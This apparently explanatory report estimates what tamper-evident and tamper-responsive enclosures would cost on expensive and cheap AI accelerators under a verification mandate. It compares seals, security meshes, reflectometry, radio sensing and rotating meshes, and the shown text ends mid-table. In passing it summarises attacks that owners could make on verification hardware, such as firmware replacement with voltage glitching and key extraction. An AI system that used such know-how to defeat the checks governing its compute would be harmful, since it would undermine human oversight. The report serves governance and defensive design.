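# What tamper-evident enclosures cost on expensive and cheap AI chips, and what that means for a mandate

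## What a tamper-evident enclosure is and how its cost is measured

A tamper-evident enclosure is a casing around one or more computer chips that shows lasting signs of interference if anyone opens, drills or alters it. Engineers have put similar protective casings around cryptographic hardware for decades. Researchers now propose them for AI accelerators, which are chips, or boards built around chips, designed to run AI computations. Graphics processing units (GPUs) are the most common kind. The casing would help a regulator or treaty partner rely on records of how the owner has used the hardware.

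The cost of an enclosure matters because accelerators differ widely in price. An enclosure that adds little to the price of the most expensive accelerator could cost more than the chip itself on a cheap one. A mandate (a law, licence condition or international agreement that requires enclosures on specified hardware) might therefore be affordable for one kind of accelerator and prohibitively expensive for another.

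### Why the hardware needs a physical boundary

Computer security usually protects a machine's owner against outsiders, but in verification of AI use the attacker may be the chip's own user, as O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. A company or government that has agreed to limit its training runs keeps the accelerators in its own building and may have strong reasons to cheat. With physical access, it could alter the circuit that counts computations. It could also copy the private key with which the chip signs its reports and use it to sign false ones. An auditor who checked only the signature could not tell the false reports from real ones.

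Current chips offer limited resistance to physical tampering. Nvidia's Confidential Compute protects data and signs reports on GPUs, but Nvidia does not design it to withstand advanced attacks by people with physical access. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, list focused ion beams and laser scanning microscopes among the tools that might extract the keys. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe an attack that needs less equipment. The attacker replaces a chip's firmware (its built-in low-level code) and disturbs the supply voltage just as the chip checks the firmware's signature, so that the check wrongly passes. They judge that software checks that rely on existing chip security would probably fail against a sophisticated owner with unrestricted access. They also think such checks may be enough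 for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to break them.

Some verification tasks might not need an enclosure. Tee and Happel propose recognising each GPU by tiny manufacturing differences instead of a stored key, and in a trial on 24 Nvidia H200 GPUs they matched 98.8% of single readings to the right chip. This would help establish where a chip is, but it would not by itself show whether the owner had altered the chip's usage counter.

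### When evidence is enough and when the enclosure must respond

O'Gara and colleagues define tamper-evident measures as those that let an inspector notice tampering quickly and cheaply but do not prevent it. A tamper-responsive enclosure (they write "tamper-respondent") detects interference as it happens and acts, for example by erasing keys. They reserve "tamper-proof" for measures that no relevant attacker has the skill or money to defeat.

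The choice between tamper evidence and tamper response depends on whether the enclosure has to support claims about the past or commitments about the future. Petrie and Aarne argue that evidence is enough to verify past use. If a developer claims that its accelerators never took part in a training run above an agreed size, the inspector has to know that the recording device stayed intact, and fear of discovery deters the developer from breaking it. This works against what security researchers call a covert adversary, who cheats only if he expects to get away with it. Petrie and Aarne's example is Volkswagen, where dozens of employees took part in rigging cars to pass emissions tests. They concede that some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated, but think it would be hard to defeat the seals on a large fraction of a data centre's accelerators without anyone noticing.

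Deterrence fails once the owner stops caring about being caught. A state that leaves a treaty and expels the inspectors still has its accelerators, which work just as well with broken seals. A binding commitment about future use, such as a promise that the chips will never run without a valid licence, therefore requires an enclosure that permanently disables the accelerator before an attacker can reach the mechanism enforcing the promise. Erasing only the signing key would prevent forged reports, but the accelerator would still work.

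The two types also have different costs. A tamper-evident enclosure probably needs no battery or self-destruct mechanism, according to Petrie and Aarne, and engineers could build it sooner. But someone has to inspect it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) makes this point about tamper-evident containers for measuring devices, and describes the tamper-proof alternative as much harder technically. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the inspection as easy, provided the chips are already tamper-evident. A false alarm in a tamper-evident casing leads to an extra inspection, while one in a self-destructing casing destroys an accelerator.

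An intermediate design uses a physically unclonable function, or PUF, which derives a secret key from tiny manufacturing differences, in this case in the casing, so that damage to the casing destroys the key. This requires no battery, but Petrie and Aarne warn that deriving the key may take seconds and that some attacks require a reaction within milliseconds.

### The flexHEG proposal and its cost budget

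Much of the current thinking about enclosures for AI hardware comes from a proposal called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. David "davidad" Dalrymple developed the original concept, and *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, a memo from August 2024, is an early description of it. The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) then commissioned a three-part report, written mainly by Petrie and Aarne. Dalrymple and Nora Ammann joined them for the overview, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025). Petrie and Aarne wrote the second part, which covers the technical details. The third part, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), covers applications to treaties.

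A flexHEG device has two components, a guarantee processor and an enclosure. The guarantee processor is a small trusted processor that monitors how the accelerator is used, checks that use against agreed rules and signs a certificate of the result, without disclosing the AI model or its data. The enclosure surrounds the guarantee processor and the accelerator, and may hold one chip or several. In the overview, Petrie and colleagues call for a tamper-proof enclosure that wipes its secrets when breached. But in the technical part, Petrie and Aarne accept tamper evidence where verification is the only purpose, and their development plan starts with a tamper-evident enclosure that engineers could retrofit to existing data centres.

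Two of the 25 design goals relate directly to cost. The added hardware should not significantly increase the total cost of a data centre, and the system should be compatible with the different types of accelerator that frontier AI developers use. The second goal covers competing high-end designs from Nvidia, Google, Amazon and others, but sets no target for cheap chips.

Petrie and Aarne suggest in a footnote that the burden might become significant at a cost increase of 1–2% in typical scenarios, 5% if developers need the system to satisfy regulations, and 20% if there is high-level buy-in. They call this a rough guess and do not derive it from buyers' behaviour or any earlier mandate. It is still the closest thing to a published budget, and it is a useful yardstick with two caveats.

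The 5% budget has to cover the guarantee processor as well as the enclosure. The related design goal concerns the total cost of a data centre, including buildings, power supply and networking, and a given sum is a smaller share of that total than of the price of the chips. If accelerators made up half the cost of a data centre (an illustrative figure), a 5% increase in the total would equal 10% of the spending on accelerators. Consumer graphics cards and chips in cameras are not part of a data centre, so the expense can't be spread over that larger total.

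### A formula for the cost share

The cost share is the lifetime cost of the enclosure per accelerator, divided by the accelerator's price:

cost share = (V + F/N + I) / P + h

V is the cost of parts and assembly per accelerator. If one enclosure holds several accelerators, its cost is divided among them. F is the fixed cost of design, testing and certification, and N is the number of units over which the maker spreads it. I is the cost of inspections over the accelerator's working life, which O'Gara and colleagues assume to be around three years. P is the accelerator's price. The last term, h, is the total of the losses that grow with the price, expressed as a fraction of it.

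The terms inside the brackets are dollar amounts that do not shrink merely because the chip is cheaper. A technician takes about as long to check a seal on a cheap board as on an expensive one, so when P falls, the same dollars become a larger fraction of it. The term h, by contrast, is a constant fraction of the price. Suppose that sealing the casing prevents repairs, so that out of every hundred accelerators, owners scrap one that a technician would otherwise have saved. The expected loss is 1% of the price, whatever the price is.

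In an invented example, V is $200, F is $10 million spread over 100,000 units, or $100 each, and lifetime inspections cost another $100 per unit. The bracket then adds up to $400, which is 1% of the price of a $40,000 accelerator, 10% for one at $4,000 and 100% for one at $400. Adding lost repairs, with h at 1%, raises the totals to 2%, 11% and 101%. For the $40,000 accelerator, lost repairs are half the total cost.

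The formula also gives the lowest accelerator price at which an enclosure fits a chosen budget. If b is the largest acceptable cost share, the enclosure fits when P is at least (V + F/N + I) / (b − h). With the same invented numbers, a 5% budget requires an accelerator costing at least $10,000, and a 20% budget lowers the minimum to about $2,100. With a 1% budget, no accelerator qualifies at any price, because h alone takes up the whole budget.

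Real hardware will not follow this arithmetic exactly. Cheap accelerators may sell in far larger numbers, which lowers F/N, and a small board takes less material to enclose. Both effects limit the rise in the cost share, but they cancel it only if the whole bracket falls in proportion to the price. The value of h can also vary, because it depends on how often a given kind of accelerator fails and whether its owner would have repaired it.

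### Five classes of hardware

"AI chip" covers products with little in common except the kind of arithmetic they perform. Five classes capture the differences that matter for an enclosure:

- Flagship accelerators are the most powerful data-centre chips, which developers link in large numbers to train and run frontier models.
- Data-centre inference cards are smaller plug-in boards for servers, meant mainly for inference, the running of models that someone has already trained.
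- Many-chip inference boards divide that work among several modest chips on one board, so that the board and not the single chip is the natural thing to enclose.
- Consumer GPUs are graphics cards for gaming and personal computers, although O'Gara and colleagues report that some customers have bought them in bulk and connected them for AI training.
- Edge accelerators are small chips or modules that run models inside devices such as cameras, robots and vehicles, far from any data centre.

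Research on verification has concentrated on the first class. For example, *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements but excludes consumer GPUs and does not assess commercial frictions.

### What published cost evidence exists

No manufacturer or researcher appears to have published a unit price for an enclosure built for an AI accelerator in any of the five classes. One reason is that almost no such products exist. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes full governance features built into chips as not yet available for most hardware. Makers of the closest existing devices also guard their designs. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices, made by IBM and Private Machines, with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the American standard for cryptographic hardware. They found little public information about how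 any of the four resists tampering.

The literature contains differing expectations about cost but no prices. O'Gara and colleagues find it plausible that the added features would not raise costs by a large percentage, because leading-edge AI chips are already expensive. They give no figures, and their argument is weaker for cheaper chips. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) is more cautious even about the most expensive chips, and describes affordable tamper protection for state-of-the-art accelerators as an unsolved challenge.

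Development budgets are easier to find. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing tamper-evidence methods to data-centre accelerators would take 2 to 10 person-years, within a programme of $10 million to $100 million for a complete flexHEG system. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, an essay from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, describes a three-year programme of around $30 million that would develop the technology far enough for industry to take over, though not necessarily to full production readiness. These figures help estimate F but leave V unknown.

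The only figures available for V are the prices of other security products. The cheapest is the trusted platform module, a small chip that stores keys. *ESAU* (2026), a paper on checking the integrity of networked devices, gives a price of $0.20 to $0.80 a unit for one Infineon model in a batch of 4,000, but the module does not enclose the accelerator. Hardware security modules, protected computers that store cryptographic keys, are a closer comparison. *SafetyPin* (2020), a design for encrypted backups, estimates the cost of serving a billion users with each of three devices. Dividing each total by the number of devices gives about $20 per SoloKey, $635 per YubiHSM2 and $18,500 per SafeNet A700.

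The spread is wide partly because the devices differ in speed. Forty of the SafeNet machines can handle the same load as 3,037 SoloKeys, but they cost about $739,000, some twelve times the $61,000 for the SoloKeys. The totals don't show how much of that difference pays for the casing and how much for certification, other functions or the seller's margin.

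## Choosing a method of tamper detection and pricing its parts

The cost of parts and assembly, V in the formula, depends mainly on how the enclosure detects tampering. Only a few of the components have published prices, so estimating V requires assumptions about the rest.

### Seals and cameras

A seal joins the parts of a casing so that nobody can open it without leaving a mark. Each seal has to be unique, since someone could otherwise break it and attach an identical one. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors nuclear material, makes its seals unique with random details, such as scratches and blobs of solder in metal caps, or optical fibres cut at random (Götte and Scheuermann, *Can't Touch This*, 2022). The agency records the pattern when it attaches a seal and later examines the seal in a laboratory for any difference.

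For an accelerator, the buyer would need one or two seals, a rigid casing and a reference picture of both. The casing matters because a seal protects only the joint it covers. Ross Anderson writes in his textbook chapter *Tamper Resistance* that early security modules in banks had switches that erased the keys when someone opened the lid, so attackers cut through the walls instead. By about 2000, the better products set their core in a block of hard, opaque resin, a technique called potting, so that cutting would at least leave traces. Anderson considers potting alone inadequate if a competent attacker has even a short time alone with the device, and the owner of an accelerator has years.

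A camera can record who approaches a sealed board between inspections. One camera covers many boards, so its cost per board is small. But the owner controls the building, the lighting and the power supply, so the camera needs its own tamper protection. The inspector also has to treat any gap in the recording as a possible breach.

Electronic seals can report their condition remotely, but they bring back the cost of a security mesh, which ordinary seals avoid. The IAEA's version consists of a cable and a monitoring device, and Götte and Scheuermann note that the device contains the same kind of mesh as a commercial hardware security module.

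### Covers that generate a key

A cover with a physically unclonable function can reveal damage without an inspector on site. Immler, Obermaier and colleagues built one from flexible printed circuit board, a standard material with many suppliers (*Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance*, 2019). A fine mesh of electrodes runs through the cover. The capacitance between two electrodes (the charge they hold at a given voltage) differs slightly from one cover to the next.

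At the factory, a circuit under the cover measures these capacitances and computes a key from them. The device encrypts its sensitive data with the key and then discards the key, keeping only some error-correction data. Each time the device starts, the circuit checks the electrodes for breaks and short circuits, measures the capacitances again and uses the error-correction data to cancel out noise and rebuild the key. Drilling through the cover changes the capacitances, so the circuit can't rebuild the key and the sensitive data stay encrypted. This protects the device even when it has no power. While the device is running, the circuit keeps checking the cover for interference.

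Immler and colleagues made 115 covers for a test device 140 mm square, compared their electrical properties statistically, and put some through physical attacks and environmental tests. They aimed for security comparable to level 3 of FIPS 140-2, the second-highest level in that version of the American standard. They assumed that an attacker would make holes at least 0.3 mm across. This figure follows from a payment-industry rule for meshes with traces about 0.15 mm wide. If the traces leave no gaps, a hole twice as wide as a trace is certain to cut one. The design is not guaranteed to detect smaller holes, although they argue that a useful attack would need either several holes or a much wider one.

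The parts to buy are a top cover, a bottom cover and the measuring electronics. Immler and colleagues give no price for any of them. Götte and Scheuermann criticise an earlier envelope from the same line of research for its expensive analogue circuitry and its limits on the area and the height of the components it could protect. That envelope also required a custom manufacturing process, which the 2019 cover avoids. Size limits could still matter for an accelerator, since two covers, each 140 mm square, have a combined area of 392 cm², less than half the surface of a casing around a full-length plug-in card.

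### Battery-backed meshes

An enclosure that must react while the attacker is still drilling, even with the mains power off, has to monitor itself constantly. Most high-security devices do this with a security mesh, a battery and a memory that holds the keys and loses its contents without power. A small circuit checks the mesh for breaks, short circuits or changes in resistance. If it finds one, it cuts power to the memory, which erases the keys.

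The electronics can be very simple. Hackaday's *An Anti Tamper Mesh Plugin for KiCad* (2021) describes a tool that draws mesh patterns for circuit boards. In a comment under the article, the tool's developer describes a common arrangement in which a few standard logic chips detect breaks and shorts. Such chips are among the cheapest in electronics, so the price of the enclosure then depends largely on the mesh, and commercial meshes vary a great deal.

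Immler and colleagues compared products from IBM and HP. IBM wrapped its module in a flexible polymer envelope made by Gore, with conductive tracks on four layers and no more than 0.3 mm between tracks on the most sensitive layer. The layout varied from device to device, and resin surrounded the whole envelope. HP used two stiff covers with a single loop of track 1 mm wide. If someone prised the covers apart, the loss of pressure on the circuit board broke several connections. HP still obtained certificates at both level 3 and level 4, the highest level, with this much coarser mesh. The only apparent difference between its two versions was that the level 4 one also erased its keys outside a set temperature range. A buyer therefore can't infer the fineness of a mesh, or its price, from the certificate.

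In the talk *Tamper-Sensing Meshes in the Wild*, Götte (as jaseg) surveyed about 30 devices and found that most had coarse meshes, made by ordinary rigid or flexible circuit-board processes with details 0.5 mm wide or larger. He concluded that silkscreen printing, which is used to make keyboard membranes, could match or beat the security of most of them. This supports a low estimate for the price of a mesh, but the surveyed devices serve other purposes and face different attackers. A state trying to break a treaty could spend far more on attacking one accelerator than a thief could earn from a typical mesh-protected device.

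Another process uses a laser to write the mesh directly onto the inside of a moulded plastic cover, then plates it with copper. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Using Laser Direct Structuring (LDS) to Create Robust Hardware Security Devices*, an article by an employee of a company in the business, gives track widths of roughly 0.13 to 0.25 mm and a laser time of under 20 seconds for two square inches of traces. At that rate, if traces filled half of a 900 cm² surface, the laser would take up to 12 minutes per enclosure, so the process suits small covers better than large ones.

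A battery also adds costs beyond its own price. Immler and colleagues explain that the maker has to switch on the alarm at the factory and keep it powered through delivery, when heat, cold and vibration are often worse than in normal use. Makers typically ship such devices by priority delivery in insulated boxes with gel packs. IBM specified one of its modules to operate only between 10 °C and 35 °C. Anderson reports that aircraft holds can reach −40 °C, and that cryptographic modules his group bought on eBay arrived dead. The same conditions could ruin a self-disabling accelerator before it reaches its owner.

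The best meshes have resisted skilled attackers. Between 2000 and 2005, Anderson and his students tried hard to break into an IBM module enclosed in a mesh and never found a way through the hardware. They did find flaws in the programming interface of the banking software that most of the module's users ran, which a mesh can't protect against.

### Reading a cheap mesh with echoes

Measuring a mesh's total resistance becomes a less reliable way to detect tampering as the mesh grows. Götte and Scheuermann calculate that a fault bypassing a 5 mm square within a 100 mm square mesh changes the resistance by about 0.25%. In a single mesh of 900 cm², the same fault would change the resistance by less than 0.03%, a difference that a small change in temperature could hide. A designer can divide a large mesh into sections and monitor each separately, or use a more informative measurement.

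Time-domain reflectometry is one such measurement. The circuit sends a sharp electrical pulse along a trace and times the echoes. Part of the pulse bounces back wherever the electrical properties of the trace change, for example at a break or where another conductor touches it. If the pulse travels at speed v and an echo returns after time t, the change lies at a distance

d = v × t / 2

because the signal has to go out and back. Signals travel along a typical circuit board at about 15 cm per nanosecond. A circuit that can separate echoes 200 picoseconds apart (a picosecond is a trillionth of a second) can therefore distinguish points about 1.5 cm apart.

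*Active Time-Domain Reflectometry for Unattended Safeguards Systems* (2016), from the American national laboratory PNNL, describes research on using this method to detect interference with the cables between parts of IAEA systems that monitor nuclear material. Those cables are often more than 100 metres long, whereas the distances in a mesh are in centimetres, which normally calls for fast and expensive instruments.

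Götte and Scheuermann (2025) built a circuit for this from standard components and described it in *High Fidelity Security Mesh Monitoring using Low-Cost, Embedded Time Domain Reflectometry*, published in the 2026 volume of *IACR Transactions on Cryptographic Hardware and Embedded Systems*. A microcontroller generates the pulse and measures the echoes, and a chip designed to strengthen HDMI video signals sharpens the pulse, according to Hackaday's *Tamper Detection With Time-Domain Reflectometry* (2026). The pattern of echoes serves as a fingerprint of the mesh. Software compares each new measurement with the fingerprint and triggers a data wipe if enough measurements in a row differ significantly.

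Götte and Scheuermann put the cost of the measuring circuit at less than €10 in components. This excludes the test meshes, which are on separate four-layer boards that plug into the circuit's six-layer board, according to their design files. Since the figure counts only components, it also seems to leave out the bare six-layer board and the soldering. The design files describe the six-layer board as expensive, but the price of a few prototypes is a poor guide to the price in mass production.

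The researchers made about 120 mesh samples for their experiments. Their software missed none of the several advanced attacks they tested, including contact with a measuring probe and fine soldering. The time resolution was better than 200 picoseconds, which they describe as a 25-fold improvement on earlier work. The circuit could also tell apart copies of the same mesh, so an attacker could not simply substitute a new one.

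A data centre would also need to know how often the alarm goes off by mistake, because the circuit registers changes in temperature and an accelerator heats up and cools down every time its workload changes. A sensible next step would be to test the circuit around a working accelerator. The hardware is still a research prototype. The published version of the board lacks a working driver chip, and the researchers soldered four alternatives on by hand. Hackaday judges that an attacker could get past the system, but only with a great deal of skill and some custom equipment.

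The work shifts expense from the mesh to the measurement, because a precise monitor lets the maker use ordinary circuit board instead of a specialised foil. The monitor's price stays the same as long as one circuit can read the whole mesh.

### Radio sensing inside the case

Radio sensing needs no mesh. Two antennas inside a metal case exchange signals, which reflect off the walls and every component. An object that enters the case alters the reflections. Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Tamper Radio*, recorded how strongly signals passed between the antennas at 500 frequencies from 2 to 9 GHz, then kept comparing new measurements with that reference. For each frequency they computed

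d = 1 − 2ab / (a² + b²)

where a is the signal strength now and b the strength in the reference. The result is 0 if the two are equal and approaches 1 as they diverge. If the strength has doubled, for instance, d is 0.2. The average over all frequencies gives a single measure of change, and the system raises an alarm when that average passes a threshold.

A robot simulated attacks by lowering needles through holes in the lid. In an empty aluminium box, the system detected needles just 0.1 mm thick once they had gone 16 mm deep. A working server was a harder test because its fans moved and its temperature changed. Staat and colleagues switched the processors between idle and full load in a cycle of about three hours, and for ten days repeatedly inserted a needle 1 mm thick to a depth of 40 mm. They first took 300 reference measurements and discarded the 30% of frequencies that fluctuated most,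 which made normal operation considerably easier to distinguish from an attack. They describe the detection as reliable, but the readings for normal operation and attack still overlapped slightly at some moments, when the system could not have detected the needle.

The ten-day result also applies only to the part of the server that the antennas covered well. Staat and colleagues used 117 of the 170 holes through which the needle could enter, leaving out two because of airflow from the fans and the other 51 because the signal there was weak. Protecting those areas would require more antennas. Sensitivity was poor close to the walls, and in the empty box a needle had little effect until it was about 10 mm inside. In a casing 4 cm high, margins of that size at the top and bottom would take up half the height. Radio sensing therefore looks better suited to a whole server than to a single card.

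The team took most of the measurements with a laboratory instrument, but also got satisfactory, though less accurate, results with a pair of commercial ultra-wideband transceivers costing less than $5 each. The system also needs a battery, because it has to treat any loss of power as a possible breach. Unlike a potted mesh, the case can be opened for an authorised repair and then measured again.

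In *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025) repeated the needle test in a desktop computer, inserting a 0.3 mm needle 20 mm deep at 250 positions. They set the threshold at the largest deviation measured without a needle, which guaranteed no false alarms in the experiment. The system detected every insertion when it used the full 7 GHz range of frequencies, but missed 77.2% when it used only a 20 MHz range around 4.79 GHz.

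This difference matters because a system that transmits across several gigahertz may conflict with radio regulations. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues therefore added a reconfigurable surface, a circuit board with 64 small reflectors that software can switch between two states. Switching them changes the path of the signals and makes them less predictable for an attacker who has built a copy of the case. With 50 random settings and the same 20 MHz range, the share of missed insertions varied between 36% and 70%. These results are still far too weak for a mandate. In addition, a threshold chosen to avoid every false alarm in one experiment may still produce some over three years across thousands of machines.

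### A rotating mesh

Götte and Scheuermann's 2022 design protects a coarse mesh by spinning it. The computer stays still while the mesh turns around it at high speed, so an attacker has to stop the mesh or work on it in motion. An accelerometer mounted on the mesh measures the acceleration caused by the rotation, which is

a = ω² × r

where ω is the speed of rotation in radians per second and r the distance from the axis. At 1,000 revolutions per minute and a radius of 10 cm, the acceleration is more than 100 times that of gravity. Halving the speed cuts it to a quarter, a change that even a basic sensor detects easily. Ordinary vibration or an earthquake produces much smaller accelerations, so false alarms from movement should be rare.

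The prototype had room for one or two Raspberry Pis, computers about the size of a bank card. It used five mesh boards, a sixth board for the monitoring circuit, a motor from a hobby drone and an accelerometer made for cars. A lamp shining on solar cells powered the rotating electronics, and infrared light carried the data. The device exceeded 1,000 revolutions per minute when clamped to a workbench, although it vibrated at high speed. The sensor's readings closely matched the theory, and errors reached 8% only at the lowest speeds.

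The weak spot is the shaft, where the mesh moves slowly and cables have to enter. Götte and Scheuermann suggest a second moving mesh there, which would add parts. They estimate, conservatively, that the motor would draw 10 watts. Over three years of continuous operation, it would use about 263 kilowatt-hours, which costs $26 at an assumed $0.10 per kilowatt-hour. A 100 watt-hour laptop battery would keep the mesh turning for ten hours without mains power.

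The design has some advantages for AI hardware, because the mesh can have gaps that let in cooling air and an authorised technician can stop the device and repair it. But every enclosure would contain a motor and bearings that wear out, and would take up far more space than an ordinary card. The components are cheap, so the obstacle is more likely to be the cost of fitting thousands of spinning devices into a data centre and maintaining them.

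### A parts list for one board

A rough parts list shows how these methods affect V. It assumes a board in a casing 27 cm long, 11 cm wide and 4 cm high, about the size of a full-length plug-in card. The casing has a surface of roughly 900 cm². The list covers three levels of protection:

- At the seal level, the casing has two seals and a camera watches the racks.
- At the mesh level, a standard circuit-board mesh surrounds the board and a reflectometry circuit checks it whenever the accelerator has power. There is no battery, so the circuit has to compare the mesh with its stored fingerprint at each start.
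- At the tamper-responsive level, a finer mesh sits in resin, a battery keeps the monitor running, and an alarm both erases the keys and disables the accelerator.

Only the tamper-responsive level could support a binding commitment about future use. A weakness of the mesh level is that an owner might alter the monitor itself while the power is off. A key derived from the mesh, as in Immler and colleagues' cover, would address this, but researchers would first have to show that echoes can reliably produce such a key.

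The list leaves out the guarantee processor and converts €10 to $12. The figures marked as assumed are round numbers chosen for illustration, not quotes from manufacturers.

| Item per board | Seal level | Mesh level | Tamper-responsive level | Basis | Grows with area? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer casing, $0.01 per cm² | $9 | $9 | $9 | Assumed | Yes |
| Two seals, $5 each | $10 | – | – | Assumed | No |
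| Share of a $320 camera watching 64 boards | $5 | – | – | Assumed | No |
| Mesh, $0.03 per cm² (standard) or $0.10 (finer) | – | $27 | $90 | Assumed | Yes |
| Components of the reflectometry circuit | – | $12 | $12 | Sourced: under €10, Götte and Scheuermann | No |
| Bare board and soldering for that circuit | – | $8 | $8 | Assumed | No |
| Protected openings for power and data | – | $10 | $20 | Assumed | No |
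| Resin, 5 mm thick, $0.02 per cm³ | – | – | $9 | Assumed | Yes |
| Battery and holder | – | – | $10 | Assumed | No |
| Light and temperature sensors | – | – | $5 | Assumed | No |
| Circuit to erase keys and disable the accelerator | – | – | $10 | Assumed | No |
| Assembly and testing, $1 per minute | $5 | $15 | $45 | Assumed | Slightly |
| Insulated shipping | – | – | $20 | Assumed | Slightly |
| **Total** | **$29** | **$81** | **$238** | | |

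Shipping belongs with V because the maker pays it for every unit, although it is not strictly a part. Only one figure has a source, and it accounts for 15% of the total at the mesh level and 5% at the tamper-responsive level, so the totals are only a guide to the order of magnitude.

In the middle column, radio sensing would replace the mesh and the reflectometry components with two transceivers, at Staat and colleagues' upper price of $5 each. Assuming $4 for antennas and $10 for a battery, the total would fall from $81 to $66. The saving is modest because the casing, the openings and the assembly would still add to the cost. The method is also a poor fit for a casing this thin because it is insensitive near the walls.

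The estimates are most sensitive to the assumed price of the finer mesh and the assumed assembly time. A specialised foil from a single supplier might cost $0.50 per cm² instead of $0.10, which would raise the tamper-responsive total from $238 to $598. If potting and testing took three hours instead of 45 minutes, the total would be $373. With both changes, it would be $733. The cost of the mesh level is less uncertain because many factories make the material it uses. If its mesh cost three times as much, its total would rise only to $135.

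### How the cost changes with the size of the board

The casing, the mesh and the resin grow with the surface they cover. The monitor, the battery, the sensors and the erasing circuit do not, as long as one of each is enough. Assembly and shipping fall between the two, but the arithmetic is simpler if they stay constant. With A as the surface of the casing in square centimetres, the table reduces to three formulas:

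- Seal level: V = $20 + $0.01 × A
- Mesh level: V = $45 + $0.04 × A
- Tamper-responsive level: V = $130 + $0.12 × A

Applying them to two smaller casings gives the following costs, all of which rest on the same assumptions.

| Casing | Surface | Seal level | Mesh level | Tamper-responsive level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 × 11 × 4 cm | about 900 cm² | $29 | $81 | $238 |
| 17 × 7 × 2 cm | 334 cm² | $23 | $58 | $170 |
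| 7 × 5 × 1 cm | 94 cm² | $21 | $49 | $141 |

The smallest casing has about a tenth of the surface area of the largest, but its enclosure costs more than half as much at every level. Cheap accelerators tend to sit on small boards, which lowers the cost of enclosing them by much less than their size would suggest.

A designer could lower the constant part of the cost by accepting a simpler monitor. At the mesh level, replacing the reflectometry circuit, which costs $20 including its board, with standard logic chips at an assumed $1 would reduce the cost of the smallest enclosure from $49 to $30. The simpler circuit would measure the mesh's resistance, which works better on a small enclosure than on a large board. A fault that bypasses a 5 mm square changes the resistance of a 94 cm² mesh by about 0.27%, roughly ten times the change in a 900 cm² mesh. The simpler circuit would still miss some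 of the slight disturbances that reflectometry detects, such as the touch of a probe.

The constant part of the cost stays constant only while one monitor can read the whole mesh. A large enclosure may need more than one, because a long trace weakens the echoes that return from its far end. If the 900 cm² casing needed three reflectometry circuits instead of one, the extra two would add $40, bringing the mesh level to $121. The cost also depends on the number of connections, because every power or data cable has to pass through the mesh without leaving a gap. An accelerator with many fast links to its neighbours would need more of these protected openings than a stand-alone card of the same size.

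## Spreading design and certification costs over production volume

In the estimate above, parts and assembly for a full-length card cost $29 to $238, yet devices with comparable protection can sell for tens of thousands of dollars. According to the abstract of a talk on Götte and Scheuermann's home-built hardware security module (HSM), commercial models cost tens of thousands of euros, while theirs costs less than €100. Part of the gap is fixed cost, F in the formula, which a maker has to recover from however many units it sells.

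### Prices of an HSM and a payment terminal

Recent public purchases put a high-end HSM at roughly $29,000 to $70,000, with €10 again converted to $12. The highest figure is a buyer's estimate from Izenpe's *Adquisición de 6 HSMs y 60 licencias* (2026), a tender from a public certification company in the Basque Country. It puts six Entrust nShield 5 HSMs and 60 client licences at €350,000 before tax, or about €58,300 for each HSM with ten licences. Registrų centras' *Sertifikavimo centro įrangos atnaujinimas* (2026), an award notice from the state enterprise that runs Lithuania's registers, records an actual price of €107,860 for two HSMs, or €53,930 each. The contract lasts three years, and bidders scored points for delivering replacement parts quickly, so the price presumably includes some service. The lowest figure comes from ChannelOnline's *Products*, a price list for American public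 bodies, which listed the Thales Luna S700 at $28,927.50 in June 2025.

IBM's HSMs would be a closer comparison because some have the highest security rating, but they don't seem to have a public price. IBM's *How to Order* refers buyers to a sales representative.

A payment terminal costs far less. In August 2026, the payments company Square sold its Square Terminal for $299 before taxes and fees. The device presumably contains tamper detection, since the card industry requires it in terminals that accept PINs. The price also includes a touchscreen, card readers, a receipt printer, a one-year limited warranty and free support.

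An HSM therefore costs about 100 to 230 times as much as the terminal. Low sales volume explains only part of this difference. Entrust's *Hardware Security Modules* reports more than 100,000 nShield HSMs in use worldwide, across the whole product family. Suppose one model costs $20 million to design and certify and sells 10,000 units. The fixed cost is then $2,000 per unit, about 3% of the Lithuanian price. Fixed costs would have to reach about $650 million to account for the whole price.

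Software, support, sales and profit must account for much of the rest. Client licences, for example, add no hardware. According to Entrust's *nShield HSM licensing*, each HSM comes with three licences and further ones cost extra. ChannelOnline's contract price for a single Thales Luna licence was $1,277.75 in small quantities, more than five times the estimated cost of parts and assembly for a tamper-responsive enclosure.

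Specialised manufacturing adds to the cost of the most secure devices. *Tamper Proof, Tamper Evident Encryption Technology*, by Isaacs, Morris and colleagues, describes how IBM and Gore worked together on a protective package for one cryptographic module and its manufacturing processes. Development can also take a long time. The German company Nitrokey spent eight years developing an HSM, including two years of testing with customers, according to ABI Research's *A Surprising New Entrant in the HSM Market*. It sells for less than €10,000, which ABI Research places at the very low end of the market.

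Neither product's price is a direct estimate of what an AI enclosure would cost. The price of an HSM includes a fast cryptographic computer and software for banks, while an AI accelerator is already a computer and needs only the protection. The terminal protects a small, cool circuit from thieves, whereas an accelerator runs hot, has many fast connections and may belong to the attacker. Square also earns fees on payments, so it may accept little or no profit on the terminal.

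The terminal's price is still a useful check on the parts list, where the smallest tamper-responsive enclosure came to $141. That would be nearly half the price of a terminal that also has a screen and a printer. Mass production could probably lower the enclosure's cost considerably, at least for a small device that gives off little heat.

### What certification tests

The FIPS 140 standard is now in its third version, FIPS 140-3. An accredited laboratory tests the device and sends a report to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which reviews it before issuing a certificate. The standard has four levels, and NIST (2026) charges a different fee for each:

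| Level | Main physical requirement | Review fee | Extra fee for a difficult review |
|---|---|---|---|
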